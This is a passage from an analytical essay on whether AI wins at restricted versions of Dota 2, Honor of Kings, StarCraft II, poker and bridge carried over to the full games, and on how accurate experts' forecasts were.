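Many specialists, including OpenAI's own, had similar expectations, believing that games this long would require new kinds of algorithm, such as *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, in which a system sets itself subgoals and learns to reach them. After beating OG, OpenAI (2019) wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". It had scaled up an algorithm that already existed when Irpan wrote.

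Irpan was more accurate about where the difficulty lay. In the matches that Berner and colleagues list up to August 2018, OpenAI Five won seven games, all in under 32 minutes, and lost five, all in more than 35 minutes. It was good at fighting early and pressing an advantage, but poor at recovering after it fell behind. In October it beat Team Lithium twice in games of about 48 minutes. More training had apparently fixed much of the weakness without the new ideas that Irpan thought were necessary.

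Players quickly changed their predictions, sometimes by too much. Before the match on August 5, 2018, Fogged, a member of the human team, half-jokingly gave his side a 20 percent chance. Afterward he put it at about 5 percent in any game where the system chose its own heroes, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. He also said the bots would win at The International. His teammate MoonMeander expected the professionals to lose a few games at first and then reach roughly even odds. The professionals won both games at the tournament.

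Fogged had good evidence that OpenAI Five could beat a team like his, but his team was far weaker than the ones at The International. Go players made the opposite mistake less often, because they could use ratings and handicap stones to measure the gap between two opponents. Dota forecasters had no such measure of the gap between a team of commentators and the world's best teams.

Even OG's players found it hard to judge the system during a game. In The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros*, N0tail, one of the players, said he had been sure OG would win the first game.

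### Did the limit of 17 heroes matter?

The Register objected that the small pool of heroes had made the game simpler. It also wrongly reported that the system could see the whole map. OpenAI Five received only the information visible to its team, but it received all of it at once, while a person has to click around the map to find it.

OpenAI itself had written in June 2018 that the limited set of heroes made the game very different from Dota at the highest level. Professional captains draft from the full pool and spend years learning which heroes work together. With only 17 heroes available, OG could not use much of that knowledge, while OpenAI Five had practiced almost entirely with those heroes.

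The small pool also made the draft easy to compute. OpenAI had trained its network to estimate the probability of winning at any moment. To draft, the system computed this estimate for every possible pair of line-ups and searched for the best pick, which is practical with 17 heroes but not with the full pool. The draft could matter a great deal. In the third game on August 5, 2018, the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the system, which estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 percent and lost.

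However, good drafting cannot explain all of the system's success. In January 2019 it beat the professional team SG Esports twice with the same heroes on both sides, and once with a line-up fixed in advance.

The ban on illusions is harder to assess because nobody played the games that would have shown which side it favored. Merlini, who played on August 5, thought it had helped the machine, which did not have to distinguish real enemies from illusions. The players later heard that OpenAI had worried that allowing illusions would favor the program, because it could control several units more precisely than any person. The paper mentions only the extra technical work that illusions would have required.

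OpenAI tested whether more heroes would have slowed learning by training separate systems on pools of different sizes. With 80 heroes, early training went at about 0.8 times the speed of training with 17. OpenAI's paper describes this as 20 percent slower and suggests that a system with the larger pool could reach a similar level with about 20 percent more training time. However, a speed of 0.8 means 25 percent more training time. If that held throughout training, a system like Rerun would need about 190 petaflop/s-days for 80 heroes, about a quarter of what the main run used.

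This result suggests that much of what the network learned about Dota did not depend on which heroes were playing. But all the systems in the comparison played their test games with the same five heroes, so the experiment measured how much a larger pool slowed learning with those five, not how well the system played the other 75. It also covered only early training, as the paper acknowledges, and a system may learn the basics of 80 heroes quickly but still take very long to play each of them at a professional level.

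OpenAI had less success expanding the real system. Before the OG match, it spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The system reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, but was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time. OpenAI had not investigated why, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the new heroes might need more time to catch up, or that training might need a better way to match opponents.

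The two results may not conflict, because in the experiment each system trained with all its heroes from the start, while in the expansion the system had to learn new heroes against opponents that had already mastered the old ones. If that caused the difficulty, a fresh run with the full pool might have avoided it. Nobody knows, because OpenAI retired the system from competition after the OG match and never released a version that could play every hero.

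A scaled-up version of the same method therefore extended the one-player win to a team of five in 20 months, but only in a restricted form of the team game. Success at the full game, with every hero and item, remains unproven. The hero-pool experiment is a reason to think the full game was within reach in 2019, but a forecaster should not count it as a success.

### Honor of Kings

The best evidence on larger hero pools comes from Honor of Kings, a mobile game by the Chinese company Tencent that resembles Dota. In August 2019 Tencent showed a one-on-one system at an entertainment fair in Shanghai. It won 99.8 percent of over 2,100 games against the public, and five professionals played it separately (GamesBeat, *Tencent Honor of Kings AI*), although Synced (2019) describes the opponents in the 2,100 games as top human players.

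Tencent then moved to teams of five. With a pool of 20 heroes, its system won all 30 games against professional teams. With 40 heroes, it won 40 of 42 between February and April 2020. In the first five days of May, it played 642,047 games against the public and won 97.7 percent. This test was far larger than Arena, and harder because only top-ranked players could enter. The 40-hero pool was the only restriction on the rules. The first 40-hero matches came about six months after the one-on-one demonstration, although by then Tencent could build on what OpenAI had published.

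OpenAI's way of training did not carry over unchanged. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared it, in the form of random line-ups from the start, with a staged *curriculum*, which begins with easy cases and makes them harder. The curriculum had three stages:

1. Divide the heroes into groups of ten, and train a separate network on each group, always with the same two teams of five.
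2. Train a single new network to imitate all of these.
3. Continue training that network on random line-ups from the whole pool.

With 20 heroes, both methods reached the target, the curriculum in 144 hours and random line-ups in 192. With 40 heroes, the curriculum took 336 hours, while random line-ups were still 400 rating points short after 480 hours. At that gap, the stronger side wins about ten games in eleven.

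Tencent's result is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's figure of 20 percent, because the extra training needed in Tencent's test rose steeply as heroes were added. But the two tests differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Tencent's final network had 17 million parameters, about a ninth as many as OpenAI Five, and may have been too small to learn 40 heroes from random games. Tencent also measured the late part of training, which OpenAI had not measured. Tencent also had to replace its drafting method, and used a tree search guided by a neural network, much as AlphaGo had done for Go.

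In October 2020, Tencent's researchers wrote that they were training a system to play all 101 heroes then in Honor of Kings. They do not seem to have published a result, and there is no sign that any other system has beaten professionals with a full pool of characters in Honor of Kings, Dota 2 or League of Legends. Musk challenged the best League of Legends team to a match in 2026, and by early December there were apparently no reports that it had taken place. He says Grok 5 can learn any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*. If Grok 5 did win, it would be by a very different method from OpenAI Five's, which relied on thousands of years of practice.

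## Did AlphaStar's win with one race on one map carry over to the whole of StarCraft II?

OpenAI restored the missing parts of Dota in stages. DeepMind went from a narrow version of StarCraft II to nearly the whole game in ten months, and it described both versions as unrestricted.

In the usual competitive form of StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. As in Dota, players see only what is near their own side's units. A player who loses every building loses the game.

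### Ten wins and one loss

On December 12, 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* (Stokel-Walker, 2019) gave their rankings as 44th and 13th. TLO normally plays Zerg, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar had learned to play only Protoss against Protoss. All ten games took place on one map, Catalyst.

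DeepMind also used a different version of AlphaStar, or *agent*, in each game of a match, so a professional who noticed a weakness in one game could not count on finding it in the next. Several of Irpan's friends wanted to see one agent play a long series against a professional. Irpan (2019) called that a strictly harder problem in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* and predicted that DeepMind would not try it.

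DeepMind announced the wins on January 24, 2019, and had MaNa play a new agent live that day. The earlier agents could observe everything near their units at once, anywhere on the map. The new agent had to move a camera around, as people do, and it lost. MaNa kept landing small forces near its base, and the agent wasted time marching its army back and forth across the map. He then used an army of Immortals to beat its large force of Stalkers, a basic Protoss unit, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019).

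The camera may not have caused the loss. The live agent had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa calculated from DeepMind's data that agents with seven days of training had lost 94 percent of their games against the December agents. He thought the camera and the short training were the most likely reasons for the loss, but he could not rule out that the December agents had the same weakness and MaNa didn't find it until the sixth game.

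DeepMind's tests had not revealed the problem. On its internal leaderboard, which ranked agents by their games against each other, the camera agent was almost as strong as one without a camera. But perhaps none of those agents attacked the way MaNa did.

### Was it already the full game?

DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, said the matches took place "without any game restrictions". This was true of the game's rules, since DeepMind had not banned any units or simplified the map, but AlphaStar could play only one race on one map. The Escapist objected that the human players faced plenty of restrictions, starting with TLO, who could not use his own race.

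Three races make six match-ups, and AlphaStar had learned one. The official online ladder, where players compete for rankings, had seven maps in 2019, so AlphaStar had played one of 42 combinations of match-up and map. As with Dota's heroes, this fraction exaggerates how much AlphaStar still had to learn.

DeepMind used the phrase "without any game restrictions" again in October 2019, for a system that could play all three races under much tighter limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) called the December version preliminary and listed what its games had left out: a limited camera, stricter action limits, two of the races and all but one map. Anyone who relied on the phrase in January would have recorded the full game as finished ten months too early.

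### How much did speed matter in the first wins?

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute (APM), fewer than either of its professional opponents, and concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

AlphaStar was limited to an average of 600 actions per minute (APM) over any five seconds, which allows 50 actions. It could still use 25 of them in a single second, a rate of 1,500 APM, and short bursts can decide a battle. Irpan (2019) reported in the first part of his post that viewers did spot bursts that fast.

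Korzekwa looked at what the players were doing during their fastest five seconds. In the second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle, when almost every action moved a unit or chose a target.

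Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and he was not confident that any of them had exceeded 450 with useful combat commands alone. One professional won without going above 215 in any fight Korzekwa checked. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. The exact figures are uncertain because Korzekwa classified the fights by eye and does not consider himself an expert player, but the gap is large.

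His analysis makes the December result much weaker evidence about strategy. The result showed that a learning system could play a complete game well enough for its speed to matter, which earlier bots with thousands of APM had not managed. It did not show that AlphaStar would beat a professional at equal speed, which nobody tested in December. The live loss could not answer that question either, because DeepMind had changed the camera and the training time together.

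### How the league worked

DeepMind rebuilt AlphaStar during 2019. The new agents first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which alone made them better than 84 percent of ranked players. They then improved through reinforcement learning in a *league*, a growing collection of agents that play each other.

The league addresses a weakness of plain self-play. StarCraft strategies can work like rock-paper-scissors, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. An agent that practices only against its latest copy may go around this circle forever. DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of old agents as opponents, as OpenAI had for Dota, and trained three kinds of agent:

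- Main agents try to beat everyone. There was one for each race.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses. There were three.
- League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. There were six.

A main agent played 35 percent of its games against current main agents and most of the rest against the frozen copies. If x is its chance of beating a given frozen copy, the probability of playing that copy was proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p gives more weight to difficult opponents. With p = 2, a copy that it beat half the time came up 25 times as often as one that it beat nine times in ten.

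Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in shorter training runs on one map, with Protoss only. An agent trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against old opponents. But the self-play agent won only 46 percent of its games against the past version that beat it most often, compared with 71 percent for the other agent. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating to 1,824.

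Training on human games mattered more than any of this. An agent trained without them reached a rating of 149, well below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. OpenAI Five had learned without human games, partly because of its shaped reward. AlphaStar's main reward was for winning, and it relied on recorded human games to find sensible strategies.

### All three races on the public ladder

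In the summer of 2019, DeepMind entered the new agents anonymously on the European ladder, against people who had agreed that they might meet an AI. The agents had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, although the game's own counter can register one of these as up to three. Korzekwa looked at player-published replays of suspected AlphaStar games. The peaks he saw were no higher than 380 actions per minute and did not occur in combat.

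AlphaStar kept some advantages over human players. It received a list of units instead of a picture, and it could aim more accurately at places outside the camera's view. TLO judged the new limits fair, but he had advised DeepMind on them and was one of the paper's authors.

Tighter action limits may have weakened AlphaStar only slightly. In the shorter training runs, halving the limit lowered the rating by only 4 points, while removing it lowered the rating by 148. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that agents without a limit spend more of their training on fine control of their units and less on learning varied strategies. But these ratings come from games against other programs, so they do not measure how much speed helps against people.

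After 44 days of training, each main agent played 30 games:

| Race | Games won | Rating | Ranked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% of players |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% of players |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% of players |

All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the top league. DeepMind had said in January that the same training would work for any race, and it did, although Protoss remained the strongest. The win carried over less fully to other maps. The game's publisher changed the ladder's map selection a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind used only the four maps that remained from the old selection instead of retraining for all seven.

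The ratings also allow a rough comparison with the December matches. Under the ladder's model, a player's chance of winning is Φ(d/568), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO. By this model, the Protoss agent would have a 46 percent chance of beating him in a game, the Terran agent 31 percent and the Zerg agent 19 percent. The version that could play the whole game would therefore not have been favored against TLO, the lower-ranked of the two professionals AlphaStar had beaten 5–0 in December, although he was not playing his usual race in those matches.

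The lag depends on the standard for full-domain play. If the standard is Grandmaster level with every race, AlphaStar met it in under a year. If it is the December result, a clean match win against a leading professional, DeepMind has not published such a match for the later version.

### How far was it from the best players?

DeepMind acknowledged that about 50 to 100 people on the ladder still did better than AlphaStar, according to the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*. Joshua Hayward, then the top British professional, studied its games and said it often made inefficient strategic decisions but carried them out very well. Another professional who studied them, Raza Sekha, saw it lose because it could not respond effectively to an opponent who built only flying units.

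Anonymous ladder games give opponents few chances to exploit an agent's weaknesses, because they don't know whom they are playing and can't study the agent first. Vinyals and colleagues noted that their test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly. A top professional might have done considerably better in a long match against one agent than the ratings predict.

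In November 2019, visitors to BlizzCon, the publisher's convention, could play against AlphaStar, and *Take That, Humans!* describes them waiting in line and losing. Serral, one of the best players in the world, reportedly played it there too. DeepMind does not seem to have published the results, and a few casual games would be weak evidence whoever won.

### What people predicted

In 2016 Irpan thought DeepMind would need five to ten years to beat a StarCraft professional, and it took just under three. After the December matches he became much more optimistic. In February 2019 he predicted that within a year AlphaStar could beat any professional in a best-of-five match, with any races and maps, if DeepMind added no limit except a camera. He still put the chance above 50 percent if DeepMind also capped bursts at about 700 actions per minute.

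DeepMind tightened the action limits, so only the second forecast counts, and the result it predicted had not happened by the end of the year. Irpan later said he had given it about a 55 percent chance, which yields a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. In July he went further, writing that he expected AlphaStar to beat everyone in the anonymous ladder games. In November he called this prediction "decidedly wrong" in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*. He had assumed that DeepMind announced tests only when it was sure of the outcome.

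Irpan was optimistic because he had noticed that reinforcement learning projects tend either to fail completely or to become very good once they have enough computing power. AlphaStar's first win over a professional had taken almost three years of research, and the second took another week of training. The writer gwern argued similarly that people overrate the small differences between human players and underrate the work needed to reach human level. AlphaStar's climb from the top 16 percent of players to the top 0.2 percent in 44 days fits this view. But this pattern doesn't predict how much training the last step needs, or whether anyone will pay for it.

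In early 2019, Korzekwa informally surveyed people, mainly his friends and colleagues, about how long it would take to see an agent that was clearly better than the best humans, used only the picture on the screen, and had human speed and reactions. Most of the 20 usable replies were about two years, and the mean, which gave more weight to respondents with more expertise, was just under four. No such agent had appeared by early 2021 or by the later date. Korzekwa warned against inferring much from the replies because he had not worded the questions carefully. Still, both these forecasts and Irpan's were too early. Researchers in the 2016 expert survey had also given a similar milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2021.

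David Churchill, a computer scientist who ran an annual StarCraft AI tournament and reviewed DeepMind's paper, gave the most accurate assessment. He said that AlphaStar was "essentially beating benchwarmers in the NBA" and had a long way to go before it could face the game's best players, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*. He added that AlphaStar needed training on each new map, while people adapt much faster. His earlier forecast of progress had been too pessimistic. In 2017 he expected a bot to need five years to beat a human, but it took 16 months.

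### Was the rest too hard, or did the work stop?

DeepMind considered the StarCraft challenge complete, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, told the BBC that the lab "may rest at this point" instead of trying to match the very best players.

AlphaStar was still improving when DeepMind stopped training it. After 27 days of training it was in the top 0.5 percent of players, with a rating of about 5,530. After 44 days its average rating was about 6,050, so the last 17 days added roughly 500 points. The true gain may be smaller, because DeepMind ended the earlier test while the rating was still rising, after players noticed three accounts with identical numbers of games and worked out that they belonged to AlphaStar.

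Few other groups had the computing power to continue from there. DeepMind trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 of Google's specialized AI processors. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes an agent from Tencent, reports that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's method failed with far less computing. The agent became competitive only after several changes, including rules to guide its choice of strategy and exploiters with more specific roles.

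Other teams got further. In 2020 the developers of StarCraft Commander, a Chinese system, reported that it had beaten top professionals in a live event with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing. In 2023 Tencent researchers called their agent ROA-Star superhuman. These results suggest that the remaining gap was not very large. But a short event, like AlphaStar's first matches, gives professionals little time to find weaknesses. As of early December 2026, no AI seems to have beaten the world's best players in a public match under limits like those of October 2019, or while playing from the picture on the screen. Recent work with language models has mostly used the game's built-in computer opponents.

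The gap in ratings is therefore probably mostly due to DeepMind ending its work on AlphaStar, but this is a less convincing explanation for AlphaStar's trouble with unusual strategies. Nine of the 12 agents in the league were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the others, and people still found new weaknesses within weeks. KataGo's developers had the same problem in Go, even though their program was already superhuman. More training might therefore have taken AlphaStar past the best players without making it hard to trick.

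## Did wins at cut-down poker, bridge and Diplomacy extend to the full games?

Poker researchers began with a simplified game that had only two players and fixed bet sizes. A program first beat professionals at that version in 2008. In 2019, another program won at a six-player table where players could choose how much to bet.

The programs played Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear on the table in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. They can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. In *limit* hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet, while in *no-limit* a player can bet all their chips at any time. Winnings are measured in big blinds. The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost,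 Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Program | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Polaris | Two-player limit | Narrowly beat a team of professionals |
| January 2015 | Cepheus | Two-player limit | Reached a nearly perfect strategy |
| Spring 2015 | Claudico | Two-player no-limit | Lost to professionals |
| Late 2016 | DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | Beat professionals |
| January 2017 | Libratus | Two-player no-limit | Beat four top professionals |
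| June 2019 | Pluribus | Six-player no-limit | Beat a rotating group of professionals |

### Learning from regret

Most of these programs learned through a form of self-play called *counterfactual regret minimization*. The program starts by choosing actions at random. After each practice hand, it calculates how much better or worse every other action would have done. This is possible because its opponents are copies of itself, so it can compute how they would have responded. It adds each difference to a running total, the action's *regret*, and then picks actions with higher regret more often. Often, it chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions with negative regret.

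Take an invented decision with three options, where the values are the chips the program can expect to win:

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in round 1 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Regret after round 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Value in round 2 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Total regret after round 2 | −1 | 6 | 3 |
| Probability in round 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In round 1 the program folds, calls and raises a third of the time each, and wins 2 chips on average. Raising would have won 3 more, so in round 2 it always raises. By then its copy has learned to answer raises, and raising loses 3 chips. Calling would have been 6 chips better than raising, and folding 2 better. In round 3 the program therefore mixes calls and raises. The full method does this at every decision, and weights each decision by how likely the cards and the other players' choices are to lead there.

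The strategy can keep swinging back and forth, so the program uses its average over all rounds. With two players, this average approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the first player won an average of v chips per hand during training, and no single fixed strategy would have improved either player's average by more than a small amount e. Then nobody can win more than v + e per hand against the second player's average strategy. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, nobody can hold the first player's average strategy below v − e. As training continues, e shrinks toward zero.

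A player who follows an exact equilibrium strategy and takes turns in both seats cannot lose in the long run, whatever the opponent does. A program that plays this way therefore doesn't need to study its opponent. Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University, who developed Libratus, said in a question session that it never looked at the professionals' cards, even after the professionals had shown them (2017, *Science AMA Series*).

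### From fixed bets to free bets

Cepheus essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, according to Pinheiro's *Poker AI* (2026). Its strategy was so close to an equilibrium that even a perfect opponent could expect to win almost nothing from it. That game has about 10¹⁴ decision points, while a player in two-player no-limit can face about 10¹⁶¹ different situations, by Sandholm and Brown's count.

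Libratus won at no-limit two years after Cepheus, even though these numbers made the remaining work look hopeless. It only had to beat people at the larger game, not solve it, and most of the situations in that game differ in ways that hardly matter, such as a bet of $201 instead of $200. Libratus first computed a strategy for a much smaller version of the game, which Brown and Sandholm call the *blueprint* in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Late in a hand, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the situation it was in, while making sure that this still fit the blueprint.

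After Claudico, an earlier program from the same university as Libratus, lost in 2015, many poker players thought that AI was far from being a threat, Brown recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Less than two years later, Libratus won by a margin that some of them had not believed possible against top players.

Brown had also expected a smaller win, as he told Pempus soon after the match in an interview for Card Player, *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*. In tests, Libratus had beaten Claudico by 10 to 12 big blinds per 100 hands, only a little more than the professionals had in 2015, so the team expected a small edge over the professionals. Libratus won by more than 14. The professionals had earned much of their 2015 margin by finding and exploiting Claudico's weaknesses. Libratus had beaten Claudico without trying to exploit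 them, which meant it was much stronger than the comparison suggested.

The professionals had nearly caught up with Libratus by the end of the first week. They had noticed that it responded poorly to certain opening bets, because it rounded unfamiliar amounts to the nearest one it had a computed response for. Each night the program computed responses to the amounts they were using most, which removed their advantage. Libratus won the 120,000-hand match by a margin that had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of arising from luck alone.

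DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta, had beaten professionals at the same game some weeks earlier. It used neural networks to judge positions, according to Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans*. Sandholm and Brown objected that its developers had published no results against earlier programs and had declined a match against one of theirs. Sandholm and Brown were rivals of DeepStack's developers, but Libratus's test was more demanding.

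### Why a third opponent removes the guarantee

With three or more players, someone can follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which sellers choose places on a ring at the same time and each wants to be as far as possible from the others.

If the ring is a clock face and three sellers stand at 12, 4 and 8, each is four hours from the nearest competitor and none can gain by moving. The positions 1, 5 and 9 are also an equilibrium, as are 2, 6 and 10. But if each seller chooses a place from a different equilibrium, the first may stand at 12, the second at 1 and the third at 6, which leaves the first two only an hour apart. This mismatch cannot happen in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium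 with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

The argument that regret minimization leads to an equilibrium also fails, because one player's loss need not be a particular opponent's gain. Nobody had proved that a program trained this way would play six-player poker well, so Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat professionals consistently rather than approximate an equilibrium.

Theory is still far behind practice. In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) proved the first safety guarantee for improving a blueprint during play with three or more independent players, seven years after Pluribus. The guarantee depends on a check after each improvement, which Pluribus did not use. Without the check, 12 percent of the improvements in one tiny three-player poker game, and 80 percent in another, gave some player noticeably more to gain by deviating.

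### Looking only a few moves ahead

Chess-style search, which stops after some moves and estimates who is ahead, can fail badly in games with hidden information. Suppose a program secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors before its opponent does. If it assumes the opponent will pick each option a third of the time, all three choices look equally good, and it may settle on rock every time, which a real opponent would notice and beat by switching to paper.

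Libratus avoided the problem by searching only in the last two of the four betting rounds, and always to the end of the hand. With six players, a hand can continue in far too many ways for that. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, wrote that the older methods could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing power.

Pluribus searches only a few moves ahead. Beyond that, it assumes each remaining player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it that leans toward folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus plans to bluff too often, for example, an opponent who leans toward calling will exploit this, so the search produces a more balanced strategy. Pluribus also calculates how it would play every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't reveal which one it has.

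This made the six-player program need far less computing than the two-player one. Pluribus computed its blueprint in eight days on a single 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours, or about $144 at the cheapest cloud prices. Libratus used about 1,200 times as many core hours, around 15 million according to PSC's *Life Isn't Chess*, an account by the supercomputing center that ran both programs. The $144 doesn't include the research that led to the method, but it does mean that a lack of hardware had not held up six-player poker.

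### Two tests against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats, against people who had each won over $1 million at poker. In the first, five professionals from a pool of 13 played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus over 12 days, for shares of a $50,000 prize. In the second, one professional at a time played 5,000 hands against five copies, which could not deliberately team up because Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were.

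The researchers used a method called AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. If Pluribus is dealt a very strong hand, for example, AIVAT subtracts the usual value of such a hand from its winnings. Without AIVAT, equally precise results would take about ten times as many hands.

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's margin, in big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
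| Darren Elias | 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Brown told Science News, in *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, that a margin of 4.8 is about what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players. But this evidence is much weaker than the evidence for Libratus, because a program only as good as its opponents would have done this well about once in 36 tries. Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this form of poker, came close to a tie.

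The professionals also had less time to look for weaknesses. On average, each of the 13 played about 3,800 hands against Pluribus, compared with 30,000 for each of Libratus's four opponents. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests nobody found a serious flaw. But the team did not release the program's code, so no one could train another program to exploit it, the way researchers later did with KataGo in Go.

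### Why did one of its creators expect so little?

Sandholm had not believed a program could do as well against several opponents. "I never would have imagined we would reach this in my lifetime," he told Scientific American in *Humans Fold*. PSC reports that when Libratus won, many experts thought the multiplayer game might be out of reach for the foreseeable future. Others expected it to cost too much, and Brown said he didn't think anybody had expected it to be so cheap.

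Yet Brown's own forecast was very good. In the 2017 interview with Pempus, he said that Libratus, with some minor improvements, could be beating humans at six-player tables within two years. The test against five professionals began about four months after those two years ended.

The pessimists had good reasons, since the method was not guaranteed to work with more players and searching to the end of every hand would have taken far too much computation. These problems ruled out a larger Libratus, but not a different kind of search. Sandholm knew the limits of the existing method better than almost anyone, which may have made it harder for him to imagine getting around them. Coulom was in the same position when he guessed that Go might take another ten years.

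The missing guarantee was also a poor reason to expect bad play. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that the two-player techniques had already worked fairly well with three players, although it was unclear whether they would reach the top level. Brown knew of this work in 2017 and thought the main difficulty was measuring whether one program playing against five people was better than they were, since the people might help each other, even unintentionally.

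Brown was less accurate about the "minor improvements". PSC writes that the two researchers essentially started over, but according to a disclosure at the end of the Pluribus paper, most of the program is earlier code from Sandholm's laboratory. The learning method and the blueprint came from the two-player work, and the limited search was the major new part. It seems fair to count Pluribus as part of the same line of work as Libratus, which it followed by about two years and five months.

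### What six-player poker left out

In the Pluribus test, every player started each hand with 100 big blinds. In an ordinary game, chips carry over from hand to hand, and some players build up much larger stacks. In a tournament, prizes depend on who survives longest, so losing all one's chips can lower a player's expected prize by more than doubling them would raise it. The World Series of Poker, which was a milestone in the 2016 expert survey, consists of tournaments, often with nine players at a table.

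Software has since filled part of this gap. *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026) describes GTO Wizard, a commercial study tool that can now work out strategies for tournament situations with up to nine players before the first shared cards appear. Solving such situations for a student is easier than winning a tournament, though. Brown told Scientific American in 2019 that the team would "close the books on poker", and there seems to have been no public match between a program and top professionals under tournament rules.

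Pluribus also played the same way against everyone. Professionals make much of their money from weak players, and a program that adjusted to a weak player's mistakes could win more. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) still describes this kind of adaptation as an open research area. Its poker contest for language models encourages adaptation by showing both players' cards after every hand.

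### General-purpose models at the poker table

Pluribus could only play poker. General-purpose language models can discuss poker strategy fluently, but in March 2026 they still played the game badly. Provost and colleagues had each of 14 models, with no special training or tools, play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker against GTO Wizard's own program, which the researchers consider superhuman.

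Every model lost. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands, slightly less than the 19 that Slumbot, the computer poker champion of 2018, had lost to the same opponent. The GPT-5.3 run cost over $1,000, about seven times the price of computing Pluribus's blueprint. GPT-4, which was about three years old, lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, roughly twice as much as a player who folded every hand.

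Some of the errors were basic. GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards had the same suit in about 2 percent of hands. It also re-raised before the shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. The GTO Wizard program doesn't adjust to its opponents, so it did not exploit this predictability as a strong human might.

Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reported that the newer GPT-5.5 lost 13 big blinds per 100 hands without help, and 6 when software described each situation and supplied advice from a library written by expert players. AI companies have released stronger models since, so these figures are probably out of date.

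### Bridge without the bidding

Bridge partners have to share information, which poker players rarely do on purpose. Two pairs compete, and each hand begins with an auction before the cards are played. Players bid for the right to name the trump suit by promising to win a certain number of tricks, and their bids also tell their partners about the cards they hold.

In March 2022, in Paris, a program from the French company NukkAI outscored eight bridge champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals. The organizers left out the auction. The program and the champions each played the same cards against the same computer opponents, controlling both their own hand and their partner's, so the test also left out defense and cooperation with a partner.

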